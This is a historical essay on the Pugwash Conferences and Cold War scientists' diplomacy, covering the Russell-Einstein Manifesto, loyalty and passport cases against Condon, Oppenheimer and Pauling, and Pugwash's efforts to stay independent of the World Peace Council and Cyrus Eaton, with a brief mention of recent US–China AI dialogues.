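# The Pugwash Conferences, Scientists' Cold War Diplomacy and Its Costs in Credibility, with Implications for US–China Dialogues on AI

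## What Pugwash was and what brokering and advocacy mean

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, Canada. For the rest of the Cold War, the conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a regular place to talk, and some participants reported what they heard to their governments. Many of the same people argued in public for arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons. Critics called them dupes of the Soviet Union or tools of the CIA. In 1995, Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The Pugwash record has some practical interest today because Chinese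 and Western scientists who work on artificial intelligence have held similar meetings since 2023.

### Bombs, tests and inspection

The atomic bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be far more powerful. The United States first tested one in 1952. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was much larger than planned and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, or fallout. One of the crew died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, treat the accident as the moment when the hydrogen bomb went from a secret matter to a public one. Rotblat studied the fallout and found that the bomb had a third stage, a second round of fission, which made it exceptionally dirty. American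 officials had tried to hide this, according to Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*.

By then the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race, each building weapons because the other did, and Britain was about to join them with its own hydrogen bomb. All sides justified their weapons as deterrence, arguing that nobody will attack a country that can destroy the attacker in return. Scientists on the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had reasoned the same way about Hitler. But deterrence works only while each side believes it could still strike back, so an improvement in one arsenal gives the other side a reason to enlarge its own.

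A ban on nuclear test explosions looked like a manageable first step in slowing the arms race. It would end the fallout from tests and make new weapon designs harder to develop. It also raised the problem of verification, or how each side could check that the other was complying. Explosions in the atmosphere leave debris that other countries can collect, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, while Soviet officials regarded inspectors as spies. Physicists had technical knowledge relevant to this dispute that most diplomats lacked.

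### From the Manifesto to Nova Scotia

Rotblat shared the fallout findings with Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and mathematician, who warned of thermonuclear war in a BBC radio broadcast on 23 December 1954. The response to the broadcast encouraged Russell to seek a joint statement by eminent scientists, with Albert Einstein's name at its head. On 18 April 1955, on a flight from Rome to Paris, the captain told Russell that Einstein had died, but when Russell reached his hotel, a copy of the statement signed by Einstein was waiting.

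Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right. Eleven people signed, nine of them Nobel laureates at the time. Only the physicist Leopold Infeld, in Poland, came from a communist country, though the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was a declared communist. Russell read the text to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. Rotblat chaired it in case anyone asked a technical question about the bomb.

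*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. It promised to do its best to avoid wording that would please one side more than the other. It also urged governments to settle every dispute peacefully and said it would welcome an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step. The project was therefore neutral between East and West from the start, but it always opposed nuclear weapons.

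Even eleven people found it hard to keep those two things apart. Joliot-Curie added a note that limited the renunciation of war to war "as a means of settling differences between States". The American geneticist Hermann Muller added a note that any reduction of armaments must be balanced and cover all of them. Muller's note matched a standing Western worry that, without nuclear weapons, the West would have nothing to offset the larger Soviet army.

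The conference took two years to arrange. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host it in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organisers then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for a meeting at a lodge in Pugwash, his birthplace. Russell sent a recorded message instead of attending, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

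Rotblat thought the meeting was more likely than not to break up in disagreement. The physicist Leo Szilard, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, feared that if the Russians recited their government's public positions, the Americans would have almost no choice but to recite theirs, and the meeting would be useless. That happened too little, if at all, to spoil the meeting. In *Leo Szilard*, an account drafted that August, Szilard rated the informal conversations above the sessions because people could respond with a frown or a smile without committing themselves to anything.

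Three committees did the main work, on the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. The closing statement of Pugwash (1957) has twenty names on it, but not Szilard's. The hazards committee judged that the danger from tests so far was small compared with natural risks, though it wanted close attention kept on fallout. That finding was awkward for anyone campaigning against tests, so it is decent evidence that the committee did more than write up its members' existing opinions. The committee had no doubt that a full-scale war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. The participants thought such a war was most likely to start with a local conflict between two smaller nations in which Russia and America intervened on opposite sides. They did not expect trust between governments to grow suddenly, and recommended small agreements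 on limited subjects.

### An organisation without members

The participants agreed to keep meeting, and a Continuing Committee of five took charge. Its members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, from the United States. The committee grew to nine in 1958, with three members from each country. It chose the places, subjects and guests. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, found that despite the talk of informality, this committee and the Secretary General held power. Rotblat was Secretary General from 1959 to 1973.

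Pugwash had no membership. People became "Pugwashites" by attending, usually after someone already involved had recommended them, and one invitation did not guarantee a second. National groups formed to represent the network at home. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. The British group began as an advisory committee set up at the first conference and took its present form in 1963, according to British Pugwash (2025). Attendance rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 at the London conference of 1962.

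The organisers designed the meetings to produce more of the talk that Szilard had valued. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued about them round a table, under a rule that nobody would later attribute a remark to its speaker. The committee set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and filled the spare hours with picnics, concerts and walks.

Two claims justified the arrangement. One was that scientists from different countries share a common language, their training in weighing evidence. Rotblat credited the success of the first meeting largely to this. About 70 per cent of the participants were physicists, many knew each other's research, and they trusted each other's honesty. The other was that people came as individuals and represented nobody. A version of that rule survives in the bylaws of Pugwash (2025), under which members of the governing Council represent no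 country or organisation and should not belong to any group that might harm Pugwash's reputation.

Kraft and Sachse call these claims useful myths. The leaders knew that participants would not set aside their national loyalties, and national posturing was constant at the meetings. But the idea of a scientific community gave people a reason to come, and to stay when the talks went badly. This reading seems fairer than that of Rotblat, a founder writing about his own life's work.

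Taking part "as individuals" also meant different things on the two sides. Communist governments chose and briefed their participants. Kraft and Sachse describe the result as a lopsided bargain, in which Soviet scientists had access to the Kremlin but little room to criticise it, while Western scientists could criticise their governments freely but often struggled to get a hearing. Governments valued Pugwash largely because of that imbalance. Washington would have been much less interested in a conversation with a Soviet academician who had no access to the leadership.

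### Broker and advocate

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. supplied the usual terms for the roles scientists play in politics. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, often to one. An "honest broker" tries to clarify the choices or add to them, and leaves the decision to someone else. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which lists flights without telling anyone where to go. He criticizes the "stealth" advocate, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding, but does not object to open advocacy.

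Pielke had in mind experts advising their own government. A Pugwash participant stood between two governments, so a broker had the wider job of carrying information and options from one to the other without pressing for a particular outcome. On the test ban, for example, a broker might tell Washington how many inspections Soviet physicists thought their government could accept, and tell the physicists why American officials wanted more. An advocate would argue that the United States should sign.

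The social scientist Taylor Dotson doubts that anybody can be a broker of this kind. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson 2022) draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that no expert has the time, information or detachment to speak for the public interest. On this view, every analysis serves somebody's interests. Dotson prefers "thoughtful partisans", who admit whose side they are on and look for second-best arrangements that both sides can accept.

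The objection is hard to fault as a description of the people at Pugwash. Nobody went to Nova Scotia indifferent to nuclear war, and the 1957 statement's preference for small agreements is close to what Dotson recommends. The objection is weaker against the distinction between brokering and advocacy. Someone with strong views can still report accurately what the other side said, including the parts that hurt their own cause, and an official can find out over time whether they do. Pielke himself thinks a single person can seldom act as a broker in a heated dispute and would give the role to committees. Pugwash had some of the qualities of such a committee, since its leaders tried to invite Westerners from across the political spectrum.

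Pugwash deliberately took on both brokering and advocacy. The participants of 1957 said scientists had a duty to enlighten the public and a duty to help form national policy, and they saw no conflict between the two. The same knowledge and the same fear of war qualified a physicist for either. When Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked British and American scientists what kind of meetings they wanted, few chose large gatherings that would address resolutions to the world. Most preferred private meetings, either to clear their own minds or to influence governments. In December 1957 the Continuing Committee agreed to keep public events rare. In September 1958, after a conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, nearly 10,000 people came to a hall in Vienna to hear ten of the scientists speak, and Pugwash issued a declaration on ending the arms race.

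Pugwash still combines brokering with advocacy. In the charter it adopted in April 2026, Pugwash (2026) calls itself a "neutral platform for dialogue" and lists eliminating nuclear weapons as a goal.

Advocacy can undermine brokering. An official who receives a message from Moscow through a physicist has to judge whether the physicist is reporting what the Russians said or what would help the physicist's cause. If the physicist has just given a speech in favour of the treaty under discussion, the official may discount the message even if it is accurate. Soviet listeners could also mistake an American scientist's own hopes for a hint of official policy.

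Brokering damages advocacy less visibly, because access depends on discretion. A scientist who learns in private that the government's public case is weak cannot say so without losing that access, and outsiders see only that the scientist says nothing. Something similar happened at Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association before Pugwash existed. Once the British government decided to build its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents with ties to the establishment blocked any antinuclear statement. By Rotblat's account, this left the association without influence, and it dissolved in 1959. But Rotblat had lost that dispute, and the vice-presidents might have said that they were protecting what influence the association had.

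### Whose trust was at stake

A group incurs a credibility cost when a particular audience withdraws trust, access or funding because of what the group says or whom it meets. Pugwash had at least five audiences, and they wanted different things.

The White House and the State Department could use a private conversation if the participants reported it accurately and otherwise kept quiet about it. They had reason to resent private citizens who seemed to be negotiating or who attacked the president's policy in the newspapers. Western governments came to accept the conferences in the 1960s and began to send advisers. Rotblat remembered this as a new problem, because those governments too then tried to use Pugwash for their own ends.

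Congress was not part of the private channel. The Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and congressional committees can summon citizens to explain their actions in public hearings. The confidentiality that an official might value in meetings with Soviet scientists could look to members of Congress like a reason to investigate.

The Soviet government wanted both a route to Western governments and a platform. Its leaders were promoting nuclear disarmament abroad while rapidly building up their own arsenal, so a group of famous scientists with the same stated aim was useful to them, but only while the West took it seriously. Some on the Soviet side understood this. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, once put forward an official request that Pugwash join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat successfully opposed it, and Topchiev then thanked him privately.

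Other scientists supplied Pugwash's participants and much of its prestige. They could judge the technical claims themselves, but they disagreed about politics, so a statement that one scientist found too mild could seem reckless to another. Each scientist who stayed away weakened Pugwash's claim to speak for science.

Pugwash had at least two publics, one American and one European. In the United States the word "peace" was suspect because so many people associated it with Soviet propaganda. Kraft and Sachse note that American funders wary of being linked with Pugwash gave their money to less contentious causes. Europeans lived where a war between the blocs would probably be fought, and the crowd in Vienna suggests that at least some of them were ready to listen. A speech that was well received in Vienna could be quoted against the speaker in Washington.

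## Loyalty investigations and passport denials of American scientists, 1947–1961

By the time American scientists began attending Pugwash meetings, their government had spent ten years investigating scientists' politics. A physicist could lose a job, a grant or a passport for having Soviet contacts or for having joined a committee during the war. Some of the suspicion had grounds. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, confessed in January 1950 to passing its secrets to Soviet agents.

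### How the system worked

In March 1947 President Harry Truman's administration began a loyalty programme under which every federal employee needed loyalty clearance to keep a job. Anyone doing secret work also needed a security clearance. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang 2001) describes how the checks spread to committees of Congress and state legislatures, which questioned scientists, and to universities, many of which fired or blacklisted those who refused to cooperate. The FBI supplied much of the evidence, typically as uncorroborated summaries of what confidential informants had said.

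By the early 1950s, even scientists with no access to secrets were under pressure over their loyalty. In the summer of 1951, the Public Health Service refused on "loyalty grounds" to give the chemist Linus Pauling $40,000 for research on blood and proteins, according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*.

A 1926 law provided that the Secretary of State "may" issue passports, and the State Department took the word as permission to refuse them. This power had mattered little for most of American history, because citizens could leave the country without a passport. In 1952 Congress made it unlawful to do so during a proclaimed emergency, and Truman's Korean War emergency was still in force in 1958. New regulations, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), denied passports to members of the Communist Party and to others whom officials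 believed to be acting under its direction or travelling to advance its cause. Officials could also require applicants to state under oath whether they had ever belonged to the party.

Foreigners faced two laws named after Senator Pat McCarran, the Internal Security Act of 1950 and the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. The first barred members of "Communist-front" organisations, which the US government believed communists secretly ran. *Visas for Visiting Scientists*, a letter in Physics Today, complained that the ban covered even people who had joined such an organisation to oppose the communists in it. Consuls made the decisions, and Time's *McCarran Curtain* explained that they leaned towards refusal because it was safe, whereas letting in the wrong person might lead to public denunciation.

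In 1952 Physics Today reported an estimate that at least half of all foreign scientists who wanted to enter the United States, and perhaps 70 per cent of French scientists, met some difficulty. The committee that gathered the cases knew of about sixty refusals or indefinite delays and thought the true number was at least three times as large. One of the scientists refused was Ernst Chain, who had shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin. After Chain was refused, the State Department planned to ask Congress to relax the visa rules, according to JTA's *State Department to Seek Change in Law Affecting Visas*.

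### Edward Condon and J. Robert Oppenheimer

On 1 March 1948 J. Parnell Thomas, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), issued a report calling the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, and had helped draft the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Thomas had fought that law.

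Thomas did not accuse Condon of any crime. The report emphasized that Condon's clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission was "pending", but this was only because the commission had a backlog. It also cited his membership of the American-Soviet Science Society, a wartime body for exchanging openly available research. The most damaging item came from a letter in which the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, wrote that Condon was in contact with a person whom a confessed Soviet agent accused of spying. HUAC left out the next sentence, in which Hoover said there was no evidence that these contacts were related to espionage.

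Scientific societies backed Condon. The Commerce Department and the Atomic Energy Commission both cleared him, and Truman greeted him publicly and denounced smears against scientists. Thomas went to prison for padding the congressional payroll. HUAC revived the charges in 1951, and Condon left for a job in industry. The committee gave him a hearing in September 1952, four and a half years after the accusation, and found no wrongdoing. In June 1954 he obtained clearance for a navy project. When a newspaper reported this in October, the Secretary of the Navy revoked the clearance, and Vice President Richard Nixon took credit for the decision while campaigning. Condon stopped seeking clearance that December.

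New York University then offered him the chair of its physics department, but withdrew the offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost the university federal money. In 1956 he found a post at Washington University in St. Louis. Wang judges that his career and reputation survived. But no clearance could settle the question of his loyalty, because any clearance could itself be attacked by another politician.

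The case against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had more substance. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance and sent him a list of allegations. Four lawyers represented him at a hearing that lasted almost four weeks in spring 1954. The three-member board voted two to one against him, and a majority of the commissioners agreed on 29 June.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its statement on Oppenheimer's "character" and "associations", which the law required it to weigh alongside loyalty. It did not find that he had given away a secret. Its strongest evidence concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had acted as intermediary in a Soviet attempt to get information about the bomb. Oppenheimer waited eight months to report the approach, and for almost four more he refused to name Chevalier. He also told an army security officer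 a detailed story about it, which he swore in 1954 had been a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The commissioners pointed out that he had lied either to the officer or in his 1954 testimony. He had also given money regularly to the Communist Party from 1937 until at least 1942, and had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

The majority denied that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb had counted against him, but one of its six examples of bad character came from that debate. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash effort, and he later described the committee as "surprisingly unanimous". Glenn Seaborg, an absent member, had written to him beforehand that he reluctantly leaned towards a crash effort, and Oppenheimer's report left out Seaborg's view. It is fair to criticize an adviser for this omission, and officials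 later had the same worry about physicists who brought back news from Moscow, but it is a poor reason to call somebody a security risk. In December 2022 the US Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

### Pauling's passport

Pauling had spoken against the hydrogen bomb and loyalty oaths. In February 1952 Ruth Shipley, who ran the Passport Division, refused him a passport, saying his travel "would not be in the best interests of the United States". He had wanted to attend a meeting in England on the structure of proteins, where scientists would debate his discovery. Pauling later told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that officials also said his anti-communist statements had not been strong enough. Months before the refusal, Soviet chemists had denounced his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism. He got a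 passport limited to England and France on his fourth try, too late for the meeting.

The next time, officials stopped Pauling mostly by not answering him. Pauling (1954) gave the dates in a letter to the Secretary of State. On 11 September 1953 he applied to go to India for a science congress that opened on 2 January, with lectures in Athens and Jerusalem on the way. He offered further information three times that autumn and heard nothing. On 15 December, the day he was to leave California, an official telephoned to say there was no decision, so he cancelled Athens. A week later the New York passport office told him that the department had refused his application and that he could appeal, so he cancelled Jerusalem. Then his lawyer learned that the refusal was only "tentative", so he could not appeal it. On 29 December an official finally listed the allegations orally. Pauling answered with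 an affidavit the next day, and the department replied that it would do nothing before 4 January, two days after the congress opened.

Pauling withdrew the application. Shipley then wrote to him that the department had been unable to act because he had come to Washington without his records. This is Pauling's own account, but he dates nearly every letter and telegram, and it shows why delay suited the department. If a deadline passed without a decision, there was no refusal for an applicant to appeal or for newspapers to report. The department refused him again in July 1954 and on 1 October. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that month, and then got his passport.

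### *Kent v. Dulles* and the case for control

The Supreme Court took up the passport rules in 1958, in a case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent and a psychiatrist, Walter Briehl. Kent had wanted to attend a meeting of the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed organisation, and both men refused to swear whether they had been communists. On 16 June the Court ruled for them, five to four. The majority held that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to withhold passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. It did not decide whether Congress could authorise this. The Court did not strike down the passport ban in the 1950 act until 1964, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*.

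Justice Tom Clark argued the government's side in his dissent. He said the 1952 law largely repeated one from 1918, which Congress had passed partly because officials suspected some travellers of working for Germany but lacked the evidence to prosecute them. Much of the proof would lie abroad, and the suspect would be gone if the government had to wait for a conviction.

A companion case, *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958), gives this argument some force. The physicist Weldon Dayton wanted a passport to take a research post in Bombay, and swore that he had never been a communist. The Secretary of State refused, for reasons printed in the appendix to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. Alfred Sarant, who had lived in Dayton's house for eight months and then next door, had allegedly belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. About a week after the FBI began questioning him in 1950, Sarant went to Mexico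 with Dayton's wife. Any security officer would have asked questions about Dayton. But the department relied on a confidential file that Dayton could not see, so he could not answer it. The Court overturned the refusal on the same ground as in Kent's case, without ruling on the secret evidence.

Espionage justified careful checks on people who handled secrets, but it is much harder to see how it justified keeping Pauling from a discussion of proteins. The checks also missed some people who gave secrets away. Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) that two mathematicians from the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, had described the agency's methods at a press conference in Moscow in September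 1960.

### Michel Magat's visa

The ruling in Kent's case helped Americans who wanted to leave the country, but not foreigners who wanted to enter it. A month later, American officials delayed a visa for the French scientist Michel Magat until it was too late for him to travel. He had been invited to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, and to the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. Magat suspected the delay was connected to 1952, when American officials had refused him a visa over what he called his "pacifist activities". In a letter to Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser of Pugwash, he asked whether it would be "proper" to hold international conferences in the United States at all. The historian Paul Rubinson describes the episode in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse.

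At their 1953 congress in Italy, geneticists asked that the next one not be held in any country likely to refuse entry over political associations. Time's *Dry Stream* described the resolution as aimed at the United States. Entry was a particular problem for Pugwash, which needed participants from communist countries and Western scientists who had spoken out against nuclear weapons. Both groups were likely to have trouble getting American visas. Pugwash first met in the United States in 1961, in Stowe, Vermont, and did not return to the country until 1970.

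Visas may not have been the reason no Pugwash conference had been held in the United States. In September 1960 Rabinowitch and two colleagues wrote to the newspapers to dispute a claim that the State Department had made one impossible by refusing to admit Chinese participants. They said the Continuing Committee had never explored holding a conference there. Still, Rabinowitch had read Magat's letter and knew that a consul could keep invited participants from attending.

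### The petition and the names

On 15 January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests. It was signed by 9,235 scientists, including 2,875 Americans and 3,769 people in socialist countries. The total later reached 11,021. Time magazine objected that the text did not mention inspection, the main American condition for a test ban.

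On 21 June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, with Thomas Dodd of Connecticut presiding, ordered Pauling to name the scientists who had helped collect signatures. He refused as a matter of conscience, saying the senators would use the names for reprisals. He did not invoke a constitutional privilege, as The Press' *Anti-Test Campaign* (1960) noted, and so risked prosecution for contempt of Congress. Two federal courts declined to intervene. On 11 October the subcommittee questioned him for four more hours, but he still refused to give the names and went home afterward.

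Dodd defended the order in a published letter, *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960). He wrote that the subcommittee accepted that most signatories had acted in good faith, and wanted to know only whether communists had helped to organise the petition or used it for propaganda. Pauling had submitted typed lists, and Dodd argued that anybody who receives a petition may ask for the original signatures. He thought talk of reprisals was preposterous, since many Americans shared Pauling's view and the administration partly shared it too.

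The point about signatures is reasonable, but the one about reprisals is unreasonable given what had happened to Condon. Senators did not have to punish anyone themselves, because a university worried about its federal grants would do so unprompted.

In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that communists had exploited the petition, according to *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961), a Reuters dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. This is a much weaker charge than saying communists organised the petition, since its author cannot control who praises it. The Senate never cited Pauling for contempt. In May the subcommittee published a staff report on Pugwash.

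### Who kept quiet

Nobody can measure how often scientists chose not to speak, but Rubinson argues that the anti-communist campaigns muted opposition to nuclear weapons until fear of fallout revived it in the late 1950s. He also describes how the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists who publicised the dangers of fallout, kept a strictly neutral political image to avoid being treated like Pauling.

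Scientists also had reasons other than fear of investigation to stay out of politics. Britain had no equivalent of HUAC, yet when Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored his first questionnaire about Pugwash, 17.5 per cent of those who replied said they did not want to be involved in anything political. Of 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered Rabinowitch's survey, thirteen opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions and doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Even ten years into the loyalty programme, 2,875 Americans signed Pauling's petition.

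The effect on travel is easier to document because it can be seen in cancelled lectures and late visas. Wang saw the same pressures in the espionage case against Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee around 2000. That case came well before the more recent investigations of scientists with ties to China.

The risk was also greater for some scientists than for others. Pauling had a chair at the California Institute of Technology and did not depend on a clearance, so he could defy a Senate subcommittee and keep making speeches. A physicist who advised the government could lose that role by losing a clearance, as Oppenheimer had. Such advisers were best placed to carry ideas between Moscow and Washington, but they had the most reason to be careful about whom they met.

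## Keeping a distance from the World Peace Council and Cyrus Eaton, 1955–1967

By 1955 the largest international campaign against nuclear weapons was the World Peace Council, a communist-led organization partly funded by Moscow. Americans were likely to assume any new group with the same aim was a branch of it, so the founders of Pugwash went to some trouble to show they were independent. A few years later they had to show their independence from Cyrus Eaton too, the industrialist who paid for their early conferences, and that cost them a good deal of money.

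### What "peace" meant in Moscow

In September 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologist, declared that the world had split into a camp of imperialism and war and a camp of peace and socialism. From then on, "peace" in Soviet usage meant the Soviet side. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, describes the campaign that followed. In April 1949 nearly 2,000 delegates met in Paris, where they condemned NATO and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. That October the movement broke off relations with Yugoslavia's peace committee because Yugoslavia's leader had quarrelled with Stalin.

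In 1950 more than half a billion people signed the movement's Stockholm Appeal, a petition to prohibit nuclear weapons. Many lived in China and the Soviet Union, but seventeen million were Italian and fifteen million French. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr refused to sign, saying he could not support an appeal that did not demand freedom of information from all countries. In November, at a congress in Warsaw, the movement set up the World Peace Council with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie as president.

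Roberts disputes the usual view that the council simply passed on Soviet policy. The Soviet party instructed its delegates before every meeting of the council's leadership, but the instructions often repeated what the delegates had themselves recommended after talking to Joliot-Curie and others. In January 1955 Joliot-Curie told a council meeting in Vienna that a nuclear war could destroy all human life. Soviet leaders had just turned against that view, since it implied that socialism might not survive, and they told their delegates to make him back down. He was ready to resign rather than do so, and they gave way. After the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the council split, and the Soviet delegates could not get it to pass a resolution supporting the invasion.

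Joliot-Curie thought independently, and Moscow did not always get its way. But Moscow supplied the movement with money and staff, and in 1949 the movement had sided with Stalin even in a dispute between communists. Western officials had good reason at the time to call it a front organisation. The label was less accurate by 1956, but an American physicist with a security clearance to protect could hardly rely on a Senate committee to recognise the change.

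Joliot-Curie was also president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which eighteen scientists' associations from fourteen countries had founded in London in 1946. The historian Patrick Petitjean thinks the federation became the scientific branch of the World Peace Council. Roberts thinks it kept its own agenda, and the best evidence for this is that from 1951 it repeatedly tried to organise a politically mixed conference of scientists on the danger of war.

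### Russell and Joliot-Curie

The two men behind the Manifesto had little in common politically. Joliot-Curie had joined the French Communist Party in 1942, during the Resistance. He ran France's atomic energy commission until April 1950, when the government dismissed him after he told a party congress that communist scientists would never give "a scrap of their science" for a war against the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell was firmly anti-communist, and in the late 1940s he had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of nuclear energy.

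On 4 January 1955 Eric Burhop, a physicist at University College London who worked closely with Joliot-Curie, wrote to a hundred scientists. He proposed an international meeting to draft a warning, to be signed by eminent people whose views varied so much that nobody could doubt its sincerity. Joliot-Curie put the same idea to Russell on 31 January. Russell agreed that the signatories should hold varied views, but he wanted to issue the statement before any conference. He told Einstein that a conference would take too long, run into visa trouble and produce disagreements that would blur the message.

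Burhop then went to Russell's house to discuss the text. The draft of 5 April opened with a call for scientists to assemble in conference, which was the part of the Manifesto that led to Pugwash. Roberts credits Joliot-Curie, the president of the World Peace Council, with getting that call included.

Russell and Joliot-Curie met in Paris on 21 April. According to a colleague of Joliot-Curie's, Russell said it was "precisely because you are a Communist that I want to work with you". Joliot-Curie still hesitated for more than two months. He suspected that the text was pacifist and asked the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg whether he should break off the talks, and Ehrenburg asked Moscow for instructions. By 17 June Russell was so exasperated that he suggested issuing separate statements. On 4 July, five days before the press conference, Joliot-Curie agreed, accepting a couple of qualifying notes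 in place of his last changes to the text.

Roberts concludes that Joliot-Curie, Burhop and the federation did at least as much as Rotblat to bring about the first conference. He relies a good deal on Burhop's memoir, which calls for some caution, but Burhop's letters from 1956 and 1957 support much of it. The federation secured the Soviet participants, and Burhop did much of the organising. If American newspapers had reported this in 1957, few Americans would have come.

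### Burhop steps aside

In 1955 Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered fission, told the organisers he expected American scientists to see the proposed conference as a communist venture and mostly stay away. Russell asked the geneticist Hermann Muller to recruit people of a "western outlook", but Muller declined because he thought himself too left-wing for the job.

In 1956 the organisers needed £8,000 for their planned meeting in India. The federation offered £500, but Rotblat refused it. He was determined to get Americans, or at least Eugene Rabinowitch, to attend, and believed any mention of the federation would put them off. Burhop complained that this attitude was losing them chances to raise money. Eaton also declined to pay for India, though he left open the possibility of a meeting in Pugwash. When Russell cancelled the Indian meeting that winter, Burhop told his colleagues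 in the federation that the main reason was lack of money, and that the crises in Suez and Hungary had added to the difficulties.

Burhop was himself a liability. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1952 the British government withdrew his passport just before a trip to the Soviet Union, and until 1962 he needed official permission to visit communist countries. He went to Nova Scotia as a member of the support staff and kept his name off the closing statement. Cecil Powell, who chaired the federation's executive, was already on the list, and Burhop thought that with both names the British group would look "very left-wing and unrepresentative of British science".

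British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* still counts 22 scientists at the first conference, leaving out Burhop. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* (Zaidi, 2023) counts 23 participants and notes that one of the official 22 was a Harvard law professor.

Burhop's tact also damaged credibility, this time on the left. Rabinowitch's article about the conference named several organisations but not the federation. Burhop accepted that secrecy had been necessary before the conference, but he now asked how far they were "justified in belittling the role of the Federation", whose branches in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would not understand the omission.

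The organisers were just as careful about awards and allies. In November 1957 Russell declined a prize from the World Peace Council because he had to be impartial and appear so. The Continuing Committee turned down a joint programme with the humanist Ethical Union and Britain's National Peace Council, and offered only to exchange a few delegates. According to Zaidi, the committee preferred modest statements on particular questions to general appeals for world peace. Rabinowitch wanted the conferences to avoid the slogans of both sides, including "coexistence" and "Crusade for freedom". The fuller name that Pugwash later adopted includes "Science and World Affairs" but not the word "peace".

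Invitations were another way to show independence. Rabinowitch wanted participants from across the political spectrum, which to him meant fewer people from the left and more whom Western governments trusted. He favored people such as Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, and Anthony Buzzard, a former director of British naval intelligence. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) quotes a May 1959 letter in which he told Rotblat that private meetings could do without the "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns". Brown, a chemist, sat on the Continuing Committee.

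### Cyrus Eaton's money and his friends

Rotblat turned down £500 from the federation because he considered it politically tainted. A few months later, Pugwash accepted a much larger gift from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, who turned out to be a bigger embarrassment. Eaton had lost a fortune in the Depression and made another in coal, steel and railways. In December 1954 he announced that he would turn his house in Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge", where intellectuals from rival countries could talk. The first group met there in August 1955. When Russell and Rotblat finally accepted his hospitality for 1957, they insisted that their conference stay separate from his other activities.

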